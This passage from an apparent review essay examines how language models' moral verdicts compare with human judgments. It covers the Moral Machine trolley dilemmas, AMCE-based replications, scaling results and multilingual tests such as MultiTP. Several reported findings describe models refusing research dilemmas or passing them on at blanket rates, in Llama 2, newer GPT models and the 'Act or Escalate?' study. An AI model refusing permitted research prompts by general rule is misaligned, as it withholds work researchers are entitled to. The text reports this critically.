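Here θ is the model's leaning as measured by separate ratings, from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If θ is 0, the model endorses the action 73% of the time in one version and 27% in the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. So a moderate pull barely changes a firm verdict, and if a model splits on a clear case, either the pull is very strong or the model had no firm verdict.

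Huang's dilemmas involve contested matters such as assisted dying, so the study doesn't measure false division directly, but it does offer a way around the problem. When the models stated a decision in their own words and other models classified it, 97.5% of 23,035 responses clearly favored one course of action. These decisions agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87 across configurations).

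Averaging can also make answers look more orderly than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), five models chose the worse of two moral violations, such as disloyalty or unfairness. The pairs came from six sets of short stories, each presented in both orders. Reversing the order changed the resulting ranking of values, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet after averaging over all the sets and orders, four of the five models had coherent, nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

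### Irrelevant text before a clear case

Unrelated text can also weaken a model's verdict on a clear case. Shaw and colleagues collected 60 "distractors", half short passages and half images, with a positive, neutral or negative mood. A passage might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers then placed a distractor before an unrelated moral scenario.

On the low-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios, negative passages reduced Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Shaw and colleagues averaged over both answer orders, so a simple preference for the first option can't explain the drop.

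The negative mood also probably caused less than half of the drop. Negative passages lowered the probability by a little over 10 points more than neutral ones did in the most affected model. Llama's probability fell after every kind of passage, including the positive ones, so the extra text itself seems to have had the larger effect.

The other models were steadier, and three of the four were very small. On 500 everyday situations from another dataset, negative passages raised Qwen3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 percentage points but had no significant effect on GPT-4.1. Images had much weaker effects than text. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help and made Gemma 3 4B and Llama more sensitive. Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

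### What instruction tuning changes

A model's training affects which error it tends to make. According to *SimBench*, instruction tuning helps a model predict people's answers when they largely agree, but base models, which haven't had this training, do better on the most divided questions.

The gain from tuning fell almost linearly as human disagreement rose (a correlation of −0.94). This correlation is between averages for groups of questions, and individual questions vary far more. In a separate analysis of individual questions, disagreement, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in error. As questions went from unanimous to maximally divided, the total variation distance fell by 0.25 for base models and rose by 0.10 for tuned ones.

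*SimBench* attributes the pattern to differences in how models are trained. Text prediction encourages a wide spread of answers because it heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people do write, while training on human preferences encourages a narrow spread because it rewards the answer that scores best.

Part of this result could arise because many base models gave the possible answers nearly equal shares on every question. Equal shares are exactly right when people are evenly divided and badly wrong when they agree, so any model that does this will show the base models' pattern. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, where 0 is the score for equal shares, and the best base model scored only 15.9. The base models' advantage on divided questions is therefore weak evidence that they can identify which questions divide people.

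*SimBench* also tried to separate the effects of tuning with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

| Effect of instruction tuning | Points |
|---|---|
| Through lower entropy in the model's predictions | −1.74 |
| Through everything else | +6.46 |
| Total | +4.72 |

On this account, tuning helps overall, but would help more if it didn't narrow the predictions. The direction of these effects is plausible, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. The analysis assumes that extra entropy improves the score by the same amount on every question, although the main finding is that a wide spread helps on questions that divide people and hurts on those where they agree. The "everything else" also includes the switch from token probabilities for base models to stated proportions for tuned ones. This switch could matter a great deal,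 because tuned models scored much worse, often far below zero, in a check that used their token probabilities.

OLMo 2's developers released versions of the models from several stages of training, and the scores of these versions don't fit neatly with blaming preference training. The overall score fell at all three model sizes after the first stage of tuning, in which models imitate example answers, and then rose at two of them after preference training. These scores combine questions people agree on with questions they don't, but they suggest that a stronger test would compare every stage, asking the questions the same way each time.

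### False division or recognized ambiguity

A 50/50 tally can mean four different things, depending on the human votes and on what happens within each wording:

| | The model splits within every wording | The model is firm, but its verdict changes with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **People largely agree** | falsely divided, through real uncertainty or failure to understand the case | falsely divided, because of the wording |
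| **People are divided** | may have recognized the ambiguity | matches the votes by accident |

Identifying these cases has to start with the human votes, because a model's answers can't establish that people agree, even when the answers are consistent across wordings. The smallest flan-t5 model was consistently uncertain about cases such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and that uncertainty doesn't reflect moral insight.

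A model that recognizes ambiguous cases should treat clear ones differently. If it splits 50/50 on both the clear salesperson case and the ambiguous case of the brother's tuition, it hasn't recognized the ambiguity. The correlation between human and model entropy shows whether a model makes this distinction, as long as researchers calculate the model's entropy within each wording. The signed entropy gap on dilemmas where people agree measures how much more divided the model is than they are.

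Libert and colleagues would still fault a model that passed these checks. They count an even split as a failure even when it is stable across wordings, because an agent that acts at random is unpredictable. This standard is reasonable for a system that controls a chemical plant, but a model that meets it can't match people who are evenly divided.

Asking the model how people would judge the case can provide further evidence. If its verdicts are split but it estimates that 95% of people would side with the man at the door, it can predict the agreement, and the fault lies in how it produces verdicts. A model's failure to choose an option such as flipping a coin is weak evidence, because Dickerson and colleagues found that models seldom choose such an option anyway.

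## Trolley dilemmas: comparing models with the Moral Machine's answers

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, turned this into a game about self-driving cars. Visitors choose whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

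### How the experiment works

Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, an athlete, a homeless person and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test the characters' species, number, age, fitness, social status and gender, with two dilemmas for each attribute. A dilemma about age, for example, sets a younger group against an older group of the same size. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining dilemma is entirely random.

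Because these features vary independently, researchers can estimate each one's effect from the same decisions. The **average marginal component effect (AMCE)** is the average change in the chance that players spare a character when one feature changes. For age, it is the share of younger groups that players spared minus the share of older groups they spared.

Suppose researchers collect 200 decisions about age:

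| | Younger group spared | Older group spared |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course spares the younger group | 80 | 20 |
| Staying on course spares the older group | 70 | 30 |

Players spared the younger group 150 times out of 200 (75%) and the older group 50 times (25%), so the AMCE for age is 0.50. In the same decisions, players kept the car on course 110 times (80 + 30) and made it swerve 90 times, so the AMCE for inaction is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10.

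The real AMCE for age was 0.49, which is the difference between how often players spared the younger group and how often they spared the older one, not the share of people who would spare the young. The two shares add up to 100%, so players spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine human AMCEs, and the last column shows them converted in the same way.

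| Preference | AMCE | Approximate share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

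The effect sizes depend partly on the experiment's design. Awad and colleagues estimate that adding dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, would roughly halve the effects of five of the character attributes.

Among the 492,921 players who completed a survey, Awad and colleagues found no reversal of any preference by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion, so the minority on these questions isn't a particular kind of person. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example. The strength of the preferences varied between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the lowest national AMCE for sparing the larger group as 0.374, in Japan.

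### Matching the average without matching any dilemma

Unlike the comparisons on everyday dilemmas, an AMCE averages over thousands of dilemmas, so a model can match it without reproducing the human split on any of them. Suppose that 75% of people would spare the younger group in every dilemma about age. Here is how four imaginary models would compare with them:

| Model | AMCE for age (people: 0.50) | Average total variation distance on one dilemma |
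|---|---|---|
| Spares the younger group on 75% of tries in every dilemma | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always spares the younger group in three-quarters of the dilemmas, and always the older group in the rest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Always spares the younger group | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Flips a coin | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The second model has the same AMCE as people, but it gives the same verdict every time it sees a given dilemma, and its answers are further from people's than coin flips would be. The third model always chooses what most people choose, so its preference is in the same direction as people's but far too strong.

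A mismatch between AMCEs is more informative than a match because it sets a minimum on how much the model's answers differ from people's. On the same set of dilemmas, the average total variation distance must be at least half the difference between the two AMCEs. If the AMCE for sparing humans over pets is 0.90 for a model and 0.58 for people, the model's probability of choosing an option differs from the share of people who choose it by at least 16 percentage points on average.

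A weak AMCE doesn't show that a model is undecided, either. If a model always spared the group crossing legally, it would be certain in every dilemma where only one group was crossing legally, but its AMCE for age in those dilemmas would be close to zero. Likewise, a human AMCE of 0.12 for gender could mean that most players ignored gender, or that many cared about it and disagreed.

The human data would allow a stricter test, since the individual decisions are public. By Awad and colleagues' counts, there are about 8,300 distinct dilemmas about age and roughly 6 million decisions on them, or more than 700 per dilemma on average, which is enough to estimate many individual splits quite precisely. The test wouldn't work for dilemmas about the number of characters, because they have about 21 million possible versions and nobody judged most of them. The replications with language models described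 below compare only the AMCEs.

### The first chatbots

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model, all now long out of date. Takemoto described each dilemma in words and asked the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 judged only 10,000 dilemmas because of its cost, while the others judged 50,000. Each model answered each dilemma once, so the study couldn't measure how much a model's answers to the same dilemma would vary.

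GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made a clear choice about 95% of the time, PaLM 2 almost always, and Llama 2 about 80% of the time. Takemoto left out a larger Llama 2 model because it so rarely chose. He also dropped individual answers without a clear choice, which could distort a model's AMCEs if the model refused some kinds of dilemma more often than others.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the answers closest to people's overall, and both favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. PaLM 2 also favored humans, but slightly preferred to spare the smaller group. Llama 2 showed almost no preference between humans and pets, and favored passengers over pedestrians. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 favored pedestrians and women more strongly than people do, and slightly favored less fit characters, whom people tend to sacrifice.

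Some of these preferences may be mistakes. When Takemoto prompted PaLM 2 to explain why it had spared the smaller group, its explanations often wrongly stated that this would result in fewer deaths. They gave the same reason for sparing less fit characters when both groups were the same size. A negative AMCE for number could therefore come from miscounting by a model that otherwise favors saving more lives.

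Takemoto suggests that language models may make more "uncompromising" decisions than people, perhaps because training rewards confident predictions. The AMCEs don't establish this, because the human AMCE is an average over millions of players, while a model's AMCE describes only that model. If three-quarters of players always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, the human AMCE would be 0.50 even though every player was uncompromising. A model with an AMCE of 1 would then be no more rigid than any one player, though it would fail to represent the quarter who spared the old.

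Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives information that the AMCE leaves out. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports 1,000 answers from GPT-4o to a single trolley question. The model answered "yes" (one person dies) 303 times and "no" (five die) 207 times, a 59/41 split among the clear answers. Under a strict count, another 436 answers contained a refusal and 54 discussed the dilemma without choosing, so the split leaves out nearly half the answers.

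### Fifty-two models

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Most judged 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. To summarize the fit, they calculated the Euclidean distance between each model's nine AMCEs and the human ones:

D = √Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²

where mₖ and hₖ are the model's and people's AMCEs for attribute k. The paper doesn't compare these distances with a coin, but the human AMCEs make that easy to work out. A coin has an AMCE of 0 for every attribute, which puts it about 1.07 from people.

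| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, 70B | 0.7–0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9–1.0 |
| Coin | about 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | about 2.0 |

The median distance for proprietary models was 0.9, so typical models from the big developers were only slightly closer to the human averages than coin flips would be. Noise explains little of this distance, because with 10,000 dilemmas, a model whose underlying preferences matched people's would have a distance of roughly 0.1 or less.

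A model's distance can be large because its preferences are too strong or because they are opposite to people's. Suppose a model always followed the human majority on the six character attributes and ignored everything else. None of its preferences would be opposite to the majority's, but its distance would be about 1.65, much larger than the coin's.

GPT-4's preferences mostly matched people's in direction but were too strong. Its AMCEs for sparing humans and for sparing the larger group were both above 0.9, so it spared each at least 95% of the time, compared with 79% and 75.5% for players. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet also had several preferences opposite to people's, favoring passengers (AMCE −0.4), less fit characters (about −0.5) and people of lower status (−0.3).

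Most GPT-4o models had a weaker preference than humans for sparing the young, with an AMCE of 0.2 for age compared with the human 0.49. They also had AMCEs of about 0.8 for legal crossing and above 0.5 for pedestrians, so these features may often have decided the verdict regardless of age. The low figure for age is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o's verdicts were divided on sparing the young.

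Takemoto's first study plotted the effect of four extra characters as the human value for the number of characters, rather than the average effect of 0.51. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto give the human value as 0.6 in some places and 0.7 in others, which suggests that they also used the four-character effect. If so, a model that matched the true human average would appear to give too little weight to numbers, and GPT-4's excess would be larger than it looks. A coin's distance would also rise to nearly 1.2.

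### Size, family and version

Larger open models tended to give answers closer to people's, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Proprietary models were closer than open ones (median distances of 0.9 and 1.2), but not closer than open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

New versions of a model didn't reliably match human answers more closely. Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.8 from the human answers, and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had a distance of 1.6. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), while a later version favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). GPT-3.5 went from a strong preference for legal crossing (0.7) to almost none within a few months in 2023, while people's views on jaywalkers presumably changed much less. A result for one version is therefore poor evidence about the next.

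*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), the newest replication, compared 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. A configuration is a model in a particular mode, such as with or without extended reasoning. The distance between the models' answers and people's was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people. At that rate, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

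The fitted line puts a model with 1 billion parameters at a distance of about 1.4, one with 100 billion at 0.9 and one with a trillion at 0.7. The smallest models are farther from the human averages than random choices would be, and even the largest are still far from them. Size explained about half of the variation in distance, but Takemoto had to rely on outside estimates of size for proprietary models.

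Models with extended reasoning came closer to people's answers than models without it, especially among small models. The fitted effects imply that the distance was about 30% shorter at 1 billion parameters, but only about 9% shorter at 100 billion. These results concern averages over many dilemmas, so they don't conflict with the finding by Ni and colleagues that reasoning models did badly on individual items that divided people. Reasoning could bring a model's weighting of the nine attributes closer to people's average even if the model still gave the same verdict every time it was asked about a given dilemma.

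After controlling for model size, a later release date didn't predict a closer match to human answers. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so we can infer little from this about models released in 2026. Takemoto also points out that nobody has shown how much a shorter distance from human answers improves moral judgment in practice.

### Who played the game

The players were volunteers. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match census data on age, gender, income and education, and the effects barely changed except for the preference for pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics had little influence on the other effects, but reweighting assumes that, for example, older women who played the game resemble older women who didn't.

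Bigman and Gray (2020) provide better evidence in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited 2,352 people in samples designed to resemble the US and UK populations. In a simplified forced-choice version of the dilemmas, these participants had the same general preferences as the Moral Machine's players. The direction of the players' preferences is therefore unlikely to be explained by who visited the site, at least in those two countries.

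Bigman and Gray's splits, however, were far more lopsided than the Moral Machine's. When asked what a car's general policy should be, 99.6% of their participants chose to save more lives and 96.1% chose to save children over the elderly. The Moral Machine's figures for both are about 75%. One reason is that Bigman and Gray asked about one attribute at a time, while the Moral Machine's dilemmas mixed several.

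Players may also have misread the pictures, since they saw icons and had to click a button to get a written description. Awad and colleagues found stronger effects in decisions where players had opened the description, and acknowledge that the published effects may be too small. The language models always read a description, so some of their apparent overconfidence could come from comparing them with people who only glanced at the icons. A fairer test would use only the decisions of players who had read the text.

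### What happens when people can refuse to choose

Bigman and Gray's main objection is that the game gives players no way to say that a car should ignore age, gender or status. They gave half of their participants a third option, to treat both groups equally, and in a second study they reworded it so that it also mentioned killing. The percentages for age and number, as Paulo and colleagues report them, changed a great deal:

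| | Two options | With "treat equally" | With the reworded third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children over the elderly | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Save more lives | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

For gender, 87.7% chose to save women when they had to pick a side, but 97.9% preferred equal treatment when they could choose it.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues argue that the original third option was attractive partly because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. They also point to their own experiment, where players could use sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. Among 585,531 users, the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained, even though players could choose the neutral midpoint. For the weak preferences, the midpoint was the most common choice. The exception was status, where players had favored higher-status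 characters in their decisions but favored equality when setting the sliders.

The sliders don't fully resolve the objection, because each one started at a position estimated from the player's earlier decisions, and people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves, as Paulo and colleagues note. The wording clearly mattered in Bigman and Gray's first study, but 61.1% still chose equal treatment of children and the elderly after the rewording. "Equal treatment" is also unclear, since it could mean ignoring age or choosing at random. The preference for sparing the young therefore looks much less settled than an AMCE of 0.49 suggests, while the preference for saving more lives remains well supported.

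Language models also behave differently when they don't have to decide. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and two from the Qwen3.5 family, on Moral Machine dilemmas and let them pass the decision on. Content filters prevented testing of two small GPT-5 models. The tested models passed the decision on in 68% to 100% of cases. The paper interprets this as recognition that the dilemmas are uncertain, but a model that passes on every dilemma may only be following a general rule about life-and-death questions. A model's AMCEs under forced choice may therefore describe answers that it would rarely give if it could pass the decision on.

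### Certain deaths and strength of preference

Players of the game also know exactly who will die. Real cars would face uncertain outcomes and might mistake a child for an adult. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. The models' dilemmas specify the deaths too, so the certainty doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it limits what we can learn about driving from either set of answers.

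The word "probability" in the definition of the AMCE can also mislead, because it refers to how often players spare a character, not to the risk that someone dies or how much more one life matters to players than another. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* points out that people who spare an infant over an elderly passenger might see the choice as very close or as overwhelmingly clear. Their choices look the same in the data. We therefore can't use the AMCE for age to decide between a 10% risk of killing a child and a 50% risk of killing a pensioner, and a language model that matched it perfectly might still weigh those risks quite differently from people.

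## Trolley dilemmas across languages and countries

The Moral Machine's worldwide averages hide differences between countries. Awad and colleagues looked for these among the 130 countries with at least 100 players. They described each country by its nine AMCEs, put them on a common scale, and grouped countries with similar profiles. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Where | What sets its players apart |
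|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | much weaker preferences for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French ties | stronger preferences for the young, higher status, women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

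The preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

These differences are mostly in strength. Even Japanese players, who had the weakest national preference for saving more lives, spared the larger group in about 69% of decisions. A separate study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), supports this with 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The overall pattern was the same in every country, but its strength varied a lot.

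The players chose to visit the site, so some national differences could reflect who played in each country. But the differences also correlate with other data about the countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the more its players' choices differed from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were also more forgiving of jaywalkers.

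Language doesn't seem to explain the clusters. They reappeared when Awad and colleagues analyzed only players who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions. Spain also fell in the Western cluster, next to Portugal, rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America. This complicates research on language models, because researchers usually look for national differences by changing the language of the prompt.

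### How MultiTP works

The largest such test is MultiTP, short for Multilingual Trolley Problems, which Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. It has these steps:

1. Write 460 short vignettes in English. Most contrast two groups that differ in one of six attributes: species, number, age, fitness, status or gender.
2. Use Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages, and list the two groups in both orders. This gives 460 × 107 × 2, or 98,440 prompts.
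3. Put the prompts to 19 models at temperature 0. Each prompt breaks off just after stating that the car should save, so that the model has to name a group.
4. For each language, calculate six preference scores. The score for age, for example, is the share of the relevant vignettes in which the model spares the younger group.
5. Calculate the misalignment score, which is the Euclidean distance between the model's six scores and the human ones.

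The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Jin and colleagues calculated an overall score by averaging the results for all the languages, giving more weight to those with more speakers.

The table shows some of the results, with a coin flip for comparison. The coin flip's score comes from converting the worldwide human AMCEs into shares. The last column is the standard deviation across languages.

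| Model | Misalignment | Variation between languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | about 0.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 14.9 |
| GPT-3 | 0.64 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.08 | 24.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.45 | 18.1 |

Overall, even the best model's choices were therefore no closer to people's than random choices. The models furthest from people had extreme preferences, especially for sparing women. GPT-4o mini, for instance, always spared humans over pets, while human players did so about 79% of the time.

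MultiTP's design makes extreme scores likely. If two groups differ only in gender and a model leans very slightly toward women, at temperature 0 it will spare the women every time. The human figures come from the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas also varied who was crossing legally, who was in the car and whether the car had to swerve, any of which could outweigh gender. When Bigman and Gray asked people about one attribute at a time, people's answers were also far more lopsided than in the Moral Machine. Part of the misalignment in MultiTP probably comes from comparing models' answers to simple questions with people's answers to complicated ones.

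GPT-3 refused to answer 12.1% of the time, and newer models refused much more often, particularly on sensitive attributes such as gender. Leaving the sentence unfinished reduced refusals but didn't eliminate them, so some scores cover only the questions a model answered.

### From languages to countries

The human data is sorted by country, while the models' answers are sorted by language. To match them, Jin and colleagues listed each country's main languages and proposed averaging a model's misalignment across them, weighted by the number of first-language speakers. If 70% of a country speaks one language and 30% another, and a model's misalignment is 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second, the country's score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59.

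This works reasonably well for Japanese or Icelandic, but badly for languages that many countries share. A model's single set of Spanish answers has to represent Spain, Mexico and Argentina, although players from Spain belong to a different cluster from Latin American players. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their translation tool can't distinguish national varieties of a language.

It is also unclear how much the mapping affects the main results. The body of the paper presents it as part of the method, but an appendix describes it as optional and says the main analysis doesn't use it. If the main scores compare every language with the worldwide average, a low score in Hindi means the model's Hindi answers resemble those of players in general, not necessarily those of Indian players.

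### How good were the translations?

A mistranslation can be mistaken for a moral difference. For example, if "large man" were translated into French as *grand homme*, which usually means "great man", the question would be about status instead of fitness.

Jin and colleagues reviewed some translations themselves and paid online workers to rate how much of the original meaning other translations conveyed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). They received 169 responses covering 44 languages. Nearly 89% of those languages averaged at least 3, the score for conveying a substantial part of the meaning. This is a low threshold for these dilemmas, because one mistranslated word can change who dies.

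The check was also limited. Eleven of the 44 languages it covered had only one rater, and another 63 languages had none. Polish scored 2.3, below Latin, but only one person rated it. Seven people rated the translation of English into English at an average of 4.5. Some raters were clearly careless, so the low scores don't prove that the translations were bad, and the high scores are weak evidence that they were good.

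A test of two Llama models in 14 languages gives a rough idea of how much wording matters. It used five paraphrases of the prompt's opening sentence, and any two in the same language produced the same answer 81% of the time. Translation rewords the whole prompt, so some of the variation between languages would probably appear even if language had no effect on a model's preferences.

When Jin and colleagues grouped the languages by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, the groups looked nothing like the three human clusters. Dutch was grouped with Tamil, Yoruba and Hawaiian, and English with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. The list of 107 languages also includes Hebrew twice, under an old code and a new one, and GPT-3's two sets of Hebrew answers fell into different groups.

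### Large differences, but no penalty for small languages

Jin and colleagues expected models to match people better in languages with more training text. They used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of text and found no such pattern. Across the 19 models, correlations between number of speakers and misalignment ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was significant. For Llama 3.1 70B, misalignment was about the same in Chinese (0.38) as in Luxembourgish (0.37), and higher in Spanish (0.68) than in Catalan (0.59).

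Scores can vary this much between languages even if the number of speakers doesn't predict them. For example, a model might score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in three widely spoken languages, and the same in three with few speakers.

The result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, for two reasons. First, the number of speakers is a poor measure of resources, because a language can have hundreds of millions of speakers and relatively little text online. Second, a model can understand a language poorly and still get a relatively good misalignment score. A model that answered at random would score about 0.50, better than the overall score of any model tested. The models usually chose the same group when the order changed (between 87% and 99.5% of the time), so they weren't answering at random, but a model can respond consistently to words it half understands and still average out near 50%.

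Models do score differently across languages on a test with right and wrong answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages, partly on moral dilemmas with majority verdicts collected from speakers of each language. Agreement with those verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The dilemmas existed in every language from the start, so poor translation can't be the main cause of these differences.

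Hindi has far more speakers than most of the languages in MultiTP, so a small number of speakers doesn't explain its last place. Some of the gap could still come from the human data, since majority verdicts are less reliable where people are more divided. The scores measure agreement with the majority, so they don't show whether models reproduce the size of the minority in any of these languages.

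### A smaller test with the original translations

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, avoided much of the translation problem by staying closer to the original experiment.

| | Jin and colleagues | Vida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 107 | the 10 on the Moral Machine website |
| Dilemmas | 460 per language | 6,500, generated with the website's own code |
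| Attributes | 6 | all 9 |
| Translation | Google Translate | the website's own, plus instructions by native speakers |
| Model's answer | the group to save | the number of a scenario, 1 or 2 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |

Vida and colleagues dropped five models because the three Llama 2 models refused every session and two large Falcon models rarely followed the instructions. Among the seven remaining models, 38% of sessions in Arabic were invalid, compared with 1% in English. Three of the seven showed no significant preferences.

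The preferences of the other four models varied with the language but didn't match those of its speakers, and none of the seven models reproduced the human clusters. The comparison is crude, however, because Vida and colleagues assigned each language to the cluster containing most of the countries where it is official. This left Spanish alone in the Southern cluster and put French in the Western one, although France itself is in the Southern cluster.

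Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest to people, with a typical error of 0.30 per AMCE. The three models without preferences had errors of 0.32 to 0.34, so Gemini was only slightly better than random choice. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B were slightly worse. As in MultiTP, it was difficult to match people's averages more closely than random choice does.

The two studies disagree about Llama 3 70B. In MultiTP, it was among the models whose choices were closest to people's, sparing humans over pets 94% of the time and the larger group 83%. In the study by Vida and colleagues, it was the furthest from people (0.67), preferring to save pets, smaller groups and people of lower status. Vida and colleagues describe some of this behavior as immoral.

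A more likely explanation is that the model misread the question. MultiTP asked whom the car should save, while Vida and colleagues asked the model to pick a scenario, and the scenarios described who would be run over. In their example, scenario 1 kills a dog, scenario 2 kills four people and a cat, and Llama chose scenario 2. If a model thought it was picking the group to save, its answers would reverse all its preferences, which is close to what they found. They didn't test this, but they suspect that wording explains why their GPT-3.5 results differ from Takemoto's, whose prompt asked which case was better for autonomous driving. If the wording of a question can reverse a model's preferences within one language, we should be slow to attribute smaller differences between languages to culture.

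### Does a language bring its speakers' morals with it?

Both studies started from the idea that a model prompted in a given language might answer more like that language's speakers, because it learned from text that reflects their values. But a model also learns from text in other languages, and its developers then train it to behave in a particular way, which may override any local values it picked up.

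Farid and colleagues found that language changed models' verdicts more than it changed their reasoning. In the explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, the best model in their test, reasoning about consequences dominated in five of the six languages, while the Hindi explanations emphasized duty more. The moral values that predicted the models' verdicts in a language had little consistent connection to the values of its speakers.

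Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a more specific version of the idea, that people who live with corrupt officials may be more forgiving of someone who pays a bribe to get a permit, and that text in their language might reflect this attitude. Powdthavee asked six leading models to rate such acts in nine languages, from Danish (very little corruption) to Bengali (a great deal), and compared the differences in ratings with differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom where those languages are spoken.

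The preregistered tests found no effect when the scenarios named the institutions openly. In a second study, which left the institutional problem implicit, the languages differed more than on private matters such as deceiving a friend (p = 0.007). The main planned comparison was with the openly worded scenarios, and the languages did not differ significantly more than on those (p = 0.086). The correlation between moral and institutional differences was only 0.16 (p = 0.21). A clear link appeared only when Powdthavee excluded Chinese, a decision made after seeing the data.

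Powdthavee argues that Chinese is a special case, because safety training and political censorship could both hide the effect. That may be right, but excluding one of nine languages because it doesn't fit makes it easy to find a false pattern. Hindi was also more permissive than Bengali, contrary to the prediction. The study's finding is best treated as a hypothesis to test on a new sample of languages. The study also compared models with measures of institutions, so even a strong result wouldn't show that the models match the moral judgments of a language's speakers.

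### Naming the country instead

A researcher can also write the prompt in any language and tell the model which country to represent. This distinguishes Spain from Mexico, which a Spanish prompt alone can't do.

Simply describing a country to a model doesn't seem to bring the model's verdicts much closer to those of the country's players. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries, each in a language of that country. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the average distance from a country's players was 0.454. Adding a paragraph about the country's values, taken from the World Values Survey, only reduced it to 0.452.

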